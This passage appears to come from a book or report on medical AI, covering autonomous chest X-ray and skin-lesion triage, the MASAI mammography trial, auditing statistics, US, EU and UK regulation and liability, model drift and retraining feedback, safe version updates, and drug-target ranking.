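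*Using Artificial Intelligence to Detect Chest X-rays with No Significant Findings* (Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues, 2022) tested ChestLink on 9,579 X-rays from primary care patients in Oulu, Finland. The software called 1,701 of them normal and was wrong about nine: four slightly enlarged hearts, four faint shadows in the lungs and one small collection of fluid. Its sensitivity was 99.8%, and it could report 36.4% of the normal X-rays on its own. People often quote the 36.4% alongside a sensitivity of 99.9%. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary on medical AI, gives both figures but cites a different study, and neither figure appears in that study's results.

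That result depends heavily on what counts as a miss. The original radiologists reported something abnormal in 156 of the X-rays that ChestLink classified as normal. Two other radiologists looked again and judged 147 of these findings insignificant, such as old rib fractures. If the original reports had been the reference standard, the sensitivity would have been about 97%. The researchers also re-read hardly any of the X-rays that both ChestLink and the first radiologist classified as normal, so the study could not detect cases that both had missed. One author works for Oxipit, which makes ChestLink.

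Plesner, Müller and colleagues, in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), tested the software on 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Its sensitivity was 99.1%, but 10 of the 130 X-rays it called normal were abnormal, so about one in 13 of its "normal" reports would have been wrong. The Finnish rate was one in 189. The Danish standard was stricter, and 72% of the Danish patients had abnormal X-rays, compared with about half of the Finnish ones. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* puts the share of abnormal X-rays in preventive screening at 1% to 20%. If 5% were abnormal, software with the Danish sensitivity and specificity would be wrong in about one "normal" report in 590.

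Radiologists also miss abnormal X-rays. Their routine reports in the Danish study identified 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones, while ChestLink missed one critical X-ray out of 617. Some of the gap may come from findings that radiologists saw but thought not worth mentioning. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a larger comparison, in which ChestLink called 9,821 X-rays normal. Clinicians had reported abnormalities in 426 of them, but only 15, or 0.15% of the 9,821, were clinically significant.

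In all of these studies a clinician had already reported every X-ray, so none shows what happens to patients when no clinician does. Louis Plesner, who led the Danish study, has since found that AI could report more than half of normal chest X-rays alone. According to RSNA's *Using AI to exclude pathology on xrays*, he still thinks a hospital should try this on new patients before anyone recommends it widely.

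DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, assesses magnified photographs of moles and other skin lesions. The NHS uses it for patients whose family doctors have referred them urgently for possible skin cancer. In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, recommended it for use while the NHS collects more evidence. NICE thought the software might roughly halve the number of urgent referrals that dermatologists have to assess, but found little evidence on how well it works on black and brown skin. Missed cancers are also hard to count without biopsies of the lesions it clears.

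### What the MASAI trial tested

The MASAI trial gave the software a much smaller decision, whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram. European screening programmes normally use two. Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the readers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, which implies that nearly nine in ten mammograms had only one reader.

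The remaining reader still matters. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of Norwegian screening data, found that 12.9% of the cancers detected at screening had scored below 10 with the version of Transpara used in MASAI. If every exam scoring below 10 had been classed as normal without a reader, those women would have been told they were clear.

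The final result concerned interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. They include the cancers that screening missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues followed about 106,000 women for two years and reported the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (2026).

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
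|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with an uncertainty range from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so the new method narrowly passed. The trial didn't establish that AI reduces the rate, because the range also includes an 18% increase, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes the result as a 12% reduction.

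Screening with AI had higher sensitivity and found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding some of them early will spare women harsher treatment later, but others may never have caused harm. The next screening rounds should help to distinguish the two groups. MASAI is still the strongest evidence for any of the four systems, because it was a randomized trial that measured what happened to the women afterwards. It supports replacing the second reader for most mammograms, but Jessie Gommers told ecancer that it doesn't support replacing radiologists, since at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

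### When a case can safely go unreviewed

Each of the four systems answers one narrow question. *Beyond autonomy* argues that medicine needs AI teammates, not AI doctors, but it makes an exception for low-risk, high-volume tasks such as reporting normal X-rays. Even then, the narrow question may not be the one the patient needs answered. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence in the United Kingdom*, give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if his chest X-ray is normal. A radiologist who reads the request form can suggest the scan, but a system given only the image can't. Somebody who knows the patient therefore has to receive the report and consider what it doesn't explain.

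The systems also leave some chance of catching an error later, and that chance varies more than their accuracy does. IDx-DR's patients come back in a year, and women in a screening programme get another mammogram. With ChestLink, the doctor who ordered the X-ray can ask for a radiologist's report if the patient doesn't improve. DERM's errors are the least likely to be caught later, since patients may not come back about a mole they believe is harmless. A clinic could partly reduce that risk by telling each patient which changes to come back for.

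Rejecting unsuitable input also protects patients. ChestLink reports only on front-view X-rays of standing adults, so it leaves out children and patients too ill to stand. A hospital should count these exclusions before estimating the savings. In the Danish study, which had already excluded some types of X-ray, ChestLink could have reported 28% of the normal X-rays, but these made up only 7.8% of all the X-rays studied.

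The last safeguard is an audit of the cases no one reviewed. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays the software has called normal. Hospitals often find reporting errors when a second radiologist disagrees with the first, and they point out that this stops working when there is no first radiologist. Staff also report few problems with medical devices, so hospitals can't rely on those reports alone to find harm.

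### How many missed cases an audit would find

Return to the invented hospital, and suppose it has 10,000 chest X-rays a month. The model closes 4,000 of them, 8 of which are abnormal. The hospital audits 200 of the 4,000, or 5%. Each missed case has a 1 in 20 chance of being in the sample, so the probability that the audit finds none of them is

0.95⁸ = 0.66

The audit finds no missed cases in two months out of three. Suppose a new X-ray machine then makes the model worse, and its misses rise from 8 a month to 40. The chance that the audit finds none of them is 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%, which is about one month in eight. A clean audit of 200 cases is therefore weak reassurance, because it is compatible with nearly 60 missed cases among the 4,000.

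To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 8 missed cases, the hospital would have to read about 1,250 of the 4,000 X-rays, which would use up almost a third of the saving. Combining the results of its monthly audits works better. After a year, the hospital has audited 2,400 of 48,000 X-rays and can expect to have found about 5 of the 96 missed cases. If it finds exactly 5, the true number could be from about 30 to 230. That estimate is imprecise, but it would show whether the model is missing many times more cases than the hospital agreed to accept.

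The hospital can also look where errors are most likely. Suppose half of the 8 missed cases are among the 400 X-rays with scores just below the cut-off. If the radiologist reads 200 of those 400, the chance that she finds none of the four is 0.5⁴, or 6%. Checking these X-rays finds errors much better than checking a random sample, but it doesn't give the overall error rate, and it overlooks cases that scored far below the cut-off because the model relied on a shortcut. A sensible audit would include both kinds of check. The hospital can also search its records for patients who had a serious lung diagnosis within a year of a "normal" report. MASAI's count of interval cancers was a similar check.

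These calculations assume that the auditor recognises every abnormality she sees, and the Danish figures suggest she won't. Having two people read each X-ray in the audit would help. Mixing some closed cases back into the ordinary worklist, without telling the readers which ones they are, would provide the audit sample and give radiologists and trainees practice with normal X-rays. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who see only difficult cases will lose their sense of what normal looks like, and that trainees will never acquire it.

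### What the law permits

In the United States, the makers of software that settles a diagnosis need the FDA to authorize it as a medical device. Some software that only advises is exempt. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January, explains where it draws the line. A program is exempt only if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern of repeated measurements such as a heart tracing.
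2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and does not replace or direct her judgement.
4. It lets her review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The previous version, from 2022, required an exempt program to offer more than one option, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*. Now, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. Urgent decisions are another matter. The agency holds that a professional with little time can't properly review the basis for a recommendation, so software for such decisions fails the fourth criterion. The guidance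 gives pairs of programs that differ in one respect:

| FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules | FDA regulates the program as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future heart and circulatory problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours |
| Drafts a report with a specific diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Analyzes the image itself to produce the findings |

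Cooley calls the guidance's treatment of urgent decisions controversial, since physicians make them all the time, and notes that the FDA cites only one article, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004, to support its worry about automation bias. There is better evidence, such as the pathology experiment by Rosbach's team, in which experts relied more on the model when they had less time. The guidance keeps software for urgent decisions under the FDA's supervision but doesn't ban it. An autonomous system like IDx-DR analyzes images and acts without a professional's judgement, so rewording its output could not make it exempt.

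US states decide who may prescribe drugs, and Utah has gone further than the others in letting AI do so. In January 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews some prescriptions for long-term conditions without a doctor approving each one. The pilot excludes drugs with a high risk of abuse, and doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug.

The EU's AI Act does not forbid a model to settle a case. In *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026) apply the Act to a system for prostate scans that closes the cases it is confident are negative and sends the rest to a radiologist. Such a system counts as high-risk, as does any AI medical device that needs an outside body's approval. Article 14 requires the manufacturer to design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret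 and override its output, and stop it. This human oversight must suit the system's risk and autonomy. Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, keep its logs and make sure that the data the hospital enters are suitable. The hospital must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it.

Neither article requires a person to look at every case. A hospital could probably comply by having trained staff audit the closed cases, with the power to switch the system off, but Shojaei and colleagues found little official guidance on how much oversight is enough. Hospitals have time to work this out because the EU has postponed its August 2026 deadline for high-risk systems. *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026), which gives the original deadline, cites a survey in which only 26% of hospital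 representatives felt ready. The new deadline is 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law, including medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

In the UK, whether a model may report on its own depends on the type of image. ChestLink has European approval to report normal X-rays alone, but Nash and colleagues explain that British rules on medical radiation require a human to sign off every report, which makes autonomous reporting illegal. Delays are also a problem, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report. The radiation rules don't apply to DERM, because it uses photographs of moles. Patients may also have a right under data protection law to refuse a diagnosis made entirely by a machine, so a clinic needs a way to send their cases to a person.

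### Who is liable

When a radiologist misses a cancer, a patient who sues has to show that the radiologist was negligent. If only software read the X-ray, there is no radiologist to blame, and Nash and colleagues say that no established framework covers this. Under the instructions for most commercial AI in radiology, the professional who uses it is responsible for every decision, which makes little sense when no professional was involved. Some people think the manufacturer should be liable, and others think the hospital that chose the software should be.

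There are good reasons to put most of the liability on the manufacturer, which knows the software best and can spread the cost over every sale. The American Medical Association has taken this position on autonomous AI since 2019, and the maker of IDx-DR carries malpractice insurance for the product. EU law is moving in the same direction. For products sold from 9 December 2026, a revised directive treats software like any other product, so a patient can claim for harm from a defect without proving negligence. The patient still has to prove the defect, and a single missed cancer doesn't do that if the manufacturer has disclosed that one "normal" report in 500 will be wrong.

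The hospital could also reasonably be liable if it ran the software on patients the instructions exclude, set the cut-off carelessly or ignored an audit. For each case it should record the software version, the score and the cut-off, because nobody can reconstruct what went wrong without them. It should agree with the manufacturer in advance on who will compensate a patient whose disease the software missed.

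A hospital may be tempted to avoid the question by having a clinician sign the reports. Suppose a radiologist has an hour to approve 400 "normal" reports, or nine seconds each. She can't catch many errors at that speed, but she is responsible for those she misses because she signed the reports. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, share this worry about clinicians who answer for outputs they can't verify. They cite an estimate that clinicians uncritically accept an AI's mistaken agreement with them in 5% to 30% of decisions.

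Omeljančiuk and colleagues conclude that clinicians must keep real authority over every use of AI in care. This is persuasive for treatment decisions that depend on what the patient values. But real authority over 400 X-rays that are almost all normal would require enough time to read them, and then the software would save no time. A hospital that doesn't want to pay for that time should say on the report that no clinician has seen the X-ray. If it insists on a radiologist's signature, it can test whether she is checking the X-rays by adding a few that are known to be abnormal. If she approves those as normal, the hospital should remove her name from the reports.

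## Keeping a model reliable through updates and retraining

A tested model can stop being reliable because the conditions in which it is used change, because its own effects enter the data used to build its next version, or because the developer replaces it.

### Drift

Drift is a change in a model's performance over time because patients, practice or data have changed. Sharon Davis and colleagues measured it in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017). They used admissions to US Veterans Affairs hospitals from 2003 to build seven models that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, then tested each on the next nine years of admissions. All seven ranked patients about as well at the end as at the start, but they increasingly overestimated risk, mainly because kidney injury had become less common. The overestimates grew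 most in the regression models.

A hospital that tracked only the AUC would have seen no change, even as its doctors treated more and more patients whose true risk was below the threshold for treatment.

When the ranking stays accurate like this, the hospital can often correct the risk estimates without retraining the model. Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 8%, but only 6% of patients now develop the disease. Multiplying every patient's odds by 0.73 roughly corrects the estimates without changing the order of the patients. A predicted risk of 20%, for example, becomes 15.5%.

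Changes in record-keeping can do more damage. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Bret Nestor and colleagues trained models on older intensive care records from a Boston hospital and tested them on later ones. The hospital had changed its record system in 2008, and the AUC of one model for predicting death fell by 0.29. When the researchers first grouped the raw entries into clinical concepts, so that two codes for heart rate counted as the same measurement, the AUC fell by only 0.06.

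Drift can also be sudden. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that alerts from the first Epic model rose 43% around the arrival of COVID-19, while the number of patients in the hospitals fell 35%. Alerts per patient therefore more than doubled, although nobody had changed the model. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off the model's alerts in April 2020.

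### When treatment changes the training data

Retraining on recent records is the obvious way to correct drift, but those records include the effects of the model's own alerts. Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients, of whom 300 would deteriorate without extra treatment. Staff treat them all and prevent half of the declines, so 150 deteriorate. A model retrained on these records would estimate the risk for similar patients at 15%, although their risk without the extra treatment is 30%.

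That figure is right for patients who get an alert and treatment. But the hospital's alert threshold is 20%, so the new version doesn't flag the next 1,000 such patients. They get no extra treatment, and 300 deteriorate. If the developer retrains the model on those records, the estimate goes back to 30% and the alerts return. Each version is accurate only for patients treated like the ones it learned from, and the patients it is used on are treated differently.

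In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (2023), Akhil Vaid and colleagues used 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate how acting on a model's predictions changes the data used for later training. They varied how often doctors followed the model and how well the treatment worked. After one retraining, a model for predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity when they held sensitivity at 90%. A new model for predicting death also did worse if the hospital already used a kidney-injury model, because treatment prompted by the kidney-injury model had changed the new model's training data. No updating method they tried worked in every situation.

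Vaid and colleagues conclude that hospitals may have to record when a model was used. A developer who knows which patients got an alert and what treatment followed can try to estimate their risk without that treatment. But if staff treat every flagged patient, there are no similar untreated patients for comparison. The hospital could withhold alerts for a random 5% of flagged patients, but in the example above that would be 50 patients, and seven or eight more of them would decline. The risk estimate would still have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Using records from similar hospitals that don't use the model is safer, if the developer can get them. A silent trial of the new version has the same problem, because staff are still acting on the old version's alerts.

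Feedback can also reinforce a model's mistakes. If a doctor accepts a false "yes" and records it as the diagnosis, the next version trains on it as if it were correct. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) examines how such errors can grow over successive updates. To prevent this, the developer should, where possible, train on diagnoses that don't depend on the model's output.

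The most troubling kind of feedback makes a harmful model look accurate. Suppose a model divides 200 patients into two equal groups, and with full treatment 40% of the high-risk group and 10% of the low-risk group die. Doctors decide from the prediction that intensive treatment is futile for the high-risk group and stop offering it. Deaths in that group rise to 60%, so 20 more people die, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.70 to 0.77. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) show mathematically that a model can harm a group of patients without losing any of its ability to rank them.

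They also show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after its launch, its use has not changed patients' outcomes. If a deterioration alert works, it should therefore seem to overestimate risk after launch. A hospital that automatically lowers those estimates may undo the benefit. Before recalibrating, it should find out whether its patients have changed or the treatment is working.

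### Updates that introduce new errors

Even when retraining on good data makes a model more accurate, the new version may be wrong about cases the old one got right. In the invented figures below, accuracy on 100 cases rises from 90% to 93%.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 86 | 4 |
| Old version wrong | 7 | 3 |

Suppose an update corrects a model's errors on seven of 100 cases but introduces errors on four others. A developer who reports only the 3-point gain in accuracy hides the four new errors, which may do more harm than the old ones because users have no reason to expect them. A radiologist who has learned over two years that her software is reliable on patients with pacemakers will probably check those images less closely, so she is less likely to catch any new errors in them.

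In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Gagan Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the table, this is 86 of 90, or 96%. Their experiments showed that an update can raise the AI's accuracy and still make people who work with it perform worse. In tests on three prediction tasks, including predicting deaths in hospital, ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates. Bansal and colleagues propose penalizing the new version during training for errors on cases the old version got right. This usually involves a trade-off between accuracy and compatibility, and the developer sets the size of the penalty.

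Compatibility with the old version isn't always worth preserving. If the old version recognised melanoma partly from a dermatologist's ink marks, an update that removed this shortcut would get some cases wrong that the old version had got right for a bad reason. Before the hospital rejects an update, a specialist should therefore review the new errors and consider how serious they are, since missing four strokes matters more than avoiding seven false alarms.

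### Unannounced changes in hosted models

A hospital that uses a language model over the internet may not know when the model has changed. The provider runs the model on its own computers and can replace it overnight while keeping the same product name. The provider can also change the hidden instructions, the safety filters or the documents the system searches, and any of these changes can alter the advice.

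*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared OpenAI's models in March and June 2023. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, partly because it had become less likely to follow instructions to reason step by step. GPT-3.5 improved at the same task. The models are old and the task isn't medical, but a model update could also stop a hospital's carefully worded prompt from working.

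Some providers offer dated versions of a model that stay fixed until withdrawn. A hospital should use one of these for clinical work and have the contract require notice before it is withdrawn. The hospital can also send the same 50 invented cases to the system every night and compare the answers with those from earlier nights. A language model's wording often varies, and sometimes its conclusions do too, so the hospital's informatician first has to measure the normal variation over a couple of weeks. After that, a jump in the number of changed diagnoses suggests that something has been updated, whatever the provider has announced.

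### Continual learning or locked releases

In principle, a model that learned from every case could adapt to a new scanner or a new disease within days, whereas a locked model grows more outdated until its next release. A hospital that, starting in spring 2020, waited a year for the next update would have spent most of the pandemic's first year using a model trained on pre-pandemic patients.

But continual learning makes all the problems described above harder to control. Treatment effects enter the training data before anyone has examined them, and a batch of wrongly coded records can change the model's advice by the next morning. The hospital also cannot compare old and new answers case by case before a change reaches patients.

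No authorized diagnostic model appears to learn from the cases it processes, although regulators don't publish enough about each product to be certain. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA said that the AI software it had authorized typically used locked algorithms. The closest examples are insulin pumps that adapt to their wearers. The iLet, which the FDA cleared in 2023, starts from a person's body weight and keeps adjusting the insulin dose in response to glucose readings. But the rule for adjusting it is fixed, and one patient's readings don't change another patient's dose.

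Most current medical AI products drift, but they do not learn or adapt as new data comes in. People often describe them as though continual learning were already normal. The head of the UK's medical regulator, for example, said of AI products, "As new data gets fed in, they learn, they adapt, they drift," according to Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*.

Locked releases are currently the better choice for diagnosis. The developer can still retrain a candidate version every week, as long as nobody uses it on patients until it passes its tests. If a change is urgent, the hospital can adjust the threshold, recalibrate the model or switch it off while waiting for the next release. The case for continual learning would be stronger for a task where the true answer arrives quickly and the model can't influence it, such as predicting whether a blood sample will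 be too damaged to analyze.

### Introducing a new version

A hospital doesn't need to repeat its full original evaluation for every small update, but it should follow these steps.

1. **Record the version with every output.** The record should include the threshold and any local settings. For a language model, it should also include the prompt and the documents the system retrieved.
2. **Keep a fixed local test set.** This is a collection of past cases with trustworthy diagnoses that the developer never uses for training. The hospital should add a new batch each year, because a set from 2022 can't show how a model handles a scanner that arrived in 2025. It should keep the old cases too and report their results separately.
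3. **Compare the versions case by case.** The statistician lists the cases that the update fixes and breaks, and a clinician reads the broken ones, looking for a common feature. Running both versions on the same cases also gives a more precise comparison. With 500 cases, the 3-point gain in the example has a margin of error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.5 if each version gets a different 500.
4. **Run the new version silently beside the old one.** Staff continue to see only the old output. For yes/no answers, specialists need to establish the truth only where the versions disagree, which in the example is 110 of 1,000 cases. The other 890 can't affect which version is more accurate.
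5. **Tell users what changed.** "Improved performance" is useless to a radiologist. A helpful notice would read, "Finds more small bleeds than the last version, but misses more in patients with a metal clip. Check those scans yourself."
6. **Keep a way back.** The informatician should be able to restore the old version, with its old threshold, within hours. The hospital should decide beforehand what would trigger this and who can order it at night. If the provider has withdrawn the old version, staff need a plan for working without the model.

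The hospital should also ask the vendor why it made each update. A security patch that leaves every output on the test set unchanged can go live quickly, but a retrained model needs all six steps, even if its version number barely changes.

### Why one bad month proves little

After the new version goes live, the hospital has to watch for errors that its tests missed. Monthly figures for the model's sensitivity can be misleading. If 20 patients a month have the disease and the model's true sensitivity is 90%, it will miss two of them on average. By chance alone, it will miss four or more in 13% of months, so its measured sensitivity in those months will be 80% or lower. Over a year, there is an 82% chance that this happens at least once.

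A real decline is also easy to overlook. If the model's true sensitivity drops to 80%, it will still miss three or fewer patients in 41% of months. A committee that reacts to each month's figure will therefore sometimes investigate a model that is working well and fail to investigate one that has declined.

A control chart reduces both problems by showing how much variation to expect from chance. In a simple version, the hospital plots the number of missed cases over the latest six months, and adds a new point each month. If n is the number of patients with the disease and m is the expected share missed, it investigates when the count exceeds

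n × m + 3 × √(n × m × (1 − m))

For six months, n is 120 and m is 0.1, so the limit is 12 + 3 × 3.3, or about 21.9. The table compares this chart with one that uses the same rule for a single month.

| | One month | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 20 | 120 |
| Missed cases expected | 2 | 12 |
| Missed cases that trigger an investigation | 7 | 22 |
| Chance of a false alarm at each check | 0.2% | 0.4% |
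| Chance of an alarm if sensitivity has fallen to 80% | 9% | About 70% |

The last row assumes that sensitivity has been 80% for the whole period. Just after sensitivity falls, five of the six months on the chart still come from before the drop, so the chart is slow to show it.

A running score called a CUSUM can detect a drop in sensitivity sooner. The hospital adds 6 points for each missed case and subtracts 1 for each case caught, but keeps the score from falling below zero. At 90% sensitivity, a typical month has two misses and 18 catches, which lowers the score by 6. At 80%, four misses and 16 catches raise it by 8. An alarm set at 30 points would detect the drop after about four months on average, with a false alarm only every few years.

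Four months is still a long time if the missed disease is dangerous, so the hospital should also watch signs that don't depend on a final diagnosis, such as the number of alerts, the share of missing inputs and the average score. If a model normally flags 200 of 1,000 patients a week, 250 flags would be about four standard deviations above normal. The cause could be a broken laboratory connection, a bad flu season or an unannounced update, and someone needs to find out which. Even when the number of alerts is normal, the wrong patients may be getting them.

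### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

A significant update to an authorized device can require a new application, which gives manufacturers a reason to leave a model unchanged. The requirement protects patients from careless updates but can leave them with an outdated model. Baker McKenzie's *AI as a medical device* (2023) describes the tension between rules designed for stable products and models that developers retrain. Updates raise a safety concern because even a small change in the data or the model may have a large effect.

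A predetermined change control plan is meant to solve this problem. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, and if the regulator authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve such plans in December 2022. The agency issued final guidance for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

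- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. It says whether they will be automatic or manual, and whether every site will get the same update.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It sets the performance criteria in advance and covers how users will learn about the change.
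- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including how several changes might interact.

For example, a company might plan to retrain a chest X-ray model once a year on images from new scanners. The plan could require a sensitivity of at least 92% on a fixed test set and no significant drop in any age group. If a retrained version reached only 90%, the company couldn't release it under the plan. The company also couldn't use the plan to turn a pneumonia detector into a cancer detector, because the device has to keep its intended use.

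A plan allows automatic updates in principle, so it could eventually allow a device to learn continually. For now, it mainly makes scheduled retraining easier. It doesn't guarantee that an update is safe for a particular hospital. The version that fixes seven cases and breaks four could pass the company's test unless the plan limits new errors. Hospitals should ask vendors whether a product has a plan, which changes it permits and how much notice they will get.

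The EU's AI Act has a similar rule. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider set out at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The Act also requires developers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into future inputs. It doesn't specify how to separate that bias from the effect of successful treatment.

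In 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, published five shared principles for change control plans. Under these principles, a plan should be limited in scope, based on risk and evidence, transparent to users, and maintained throughout the product's life. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* explains that the UK's 2002 device regulations don't yet formally include these plans, although the agency supports their use. NHS England's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* describes applying a change control plan to a language-model tool in AI Airlock, the MHRA's programme for trying out new regulatory ideas.

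### The UK commission's proposals

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) recommended larger changes on 10 September. The commission, an independent body the MHRA had set up a year earlier, gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people. Its basic criticism is that current rules suit products a regulator can assess once. The commission says that models need timely updates to stay safe, which the present framework doesn't easily allow (quoted in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*).

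One of its 44 recommendations is to introduce change control plans, including for adaptive devices, that limit the scope of each planned change. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* notes that this resembles the American approach. Two other recommendations would change how a model enters use and what happens afterwards.

The first is staged authorization, which the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would use a new model under close supervision and tight restrictions, and the manufacturer would get fuller authorization only after the model had performed well in real care. The second is continuous monitoring for as long as a device is in use. Manufacturers would report more regularly on performance, including any decline, and the MHRA would get stronger enforcement powers, including fines.

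Staged authorization could produce much better evidence than another test on old records. One hospital with 20 diseased patients a month would have 120 after six months, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within about 5 percentage points. Ten such hospitals together could estimate it to within about 2 points. The hospitals would have to record the model's output before a supervising doctor corrects it. Otherwise the first stage would show only that the doctor and the model are safe together, and the regulator might wrongly conclude that the model needs less supervision.

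Somebody has to pay for the work of monitoring. Mondaq expects a heavier burden on the hospitals and companies involved, and Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, told the MHRA that the real test is whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to do it. The commission wants contracts to state which safety duties belong to the manufacturer and which to the hospital. That would help with updates in particular, because hospitals need to know about a new version before they can check it, and manufacturers need hospitals' results to detect a local fall in accuracy.

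The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). The same day, the MHRA opened applications for a third phase of AI Airlock, which covers how to monitor devices after they reach the market.

Acceptance hasn't yet changed the law. According to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), the MHRA intends to publish draft guidance on change control plans by December 2026 and a detailed timetable for the reforms by spring 2027. It has promised only to explore possible routes to staged authorization. Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) adds that the MHRA will consult by spring 2027 on which software counts as a medical device and how to classify it, before the government changes the rules. In the meantime,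 British hospitals that update a model will have to use their own contracts to set the notice period and secure the right to test a new version and return to the old one.

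## Choosing a drug target from a model's ranking

A model's ranking of drug targets only narrows the choice, and the experiments and trials that follow are slow and expensive. *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* (2026) reports that a new drug usually takes 10 to 15 years and costs more than $2 billion. About half of the drugs that fail do so because they don't work, and about a quarter because they aren't safe. A poor choice of target can cause either kind of failure, even when the chemistry is good.

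### What makes a good target

A good target helps to cause the disease, a drug can reach it, and acting on it does little harm elsewhere in the body. A molecule can have one of these properties without the others. People who go on to have heart attacks often have high levels of C-reactive protein, but genetic studies suggest that the protein doesn't cause heart disease, so a drug that lowered it probably wouldn't prevent heart attacks. The protein KRAS drives many cancers, but for about 30 years chemists couldn't find a drug that would bind to its smooth surface.

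Safety is hard to judge in advance because many genes affect more than one disease. *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* (Tsepilov, Suveges and colleagues, 2026) found that 64% of the genes linked to any disease were linked to at least two. One variant of the gene APOE raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but is associated with a lower risk of macular degeneration, which destroys central vision. A drug that reversed the variant's effects might protect against Alzheimer's but raise the risk of macular degeneration.

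### How models rank candidates

Genetic scores start from genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of people with and without a disease at millions of positions. A variant that is more common in people with the disease is a useful clue because people inherit it before they fall ill, so the disease can't have caused it. But a variant usually lies near several genes, so Open Targets, a partnership of research institutes and drug companies, uses a model called locus-to-gene to give each nearby gene a score between 0 and 1. The model's inputs include the gene's distance from the variant, whether the variant alters the gene's protein, and whether it changes the gene's activity.

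Tsepilov and colleagues ran the latest version of the model on 100,526 studies and linked 78% of all protein-coding genes to at least one disease or bodily measurement. A link to some trait therefore doesn't set a gene apart, and researchers need to look at the evidence behind it. In 81% of cases the model picked the gene nearest to the variant, and nearly half of those picks had no support from a change in the protein or in the gene's activity. The nearest gene is often, but not always, the right one. For one variant linked to inflammatory bowel disease, the model picked MST1, the third-closest gene, because several kinds of activity data supported it.

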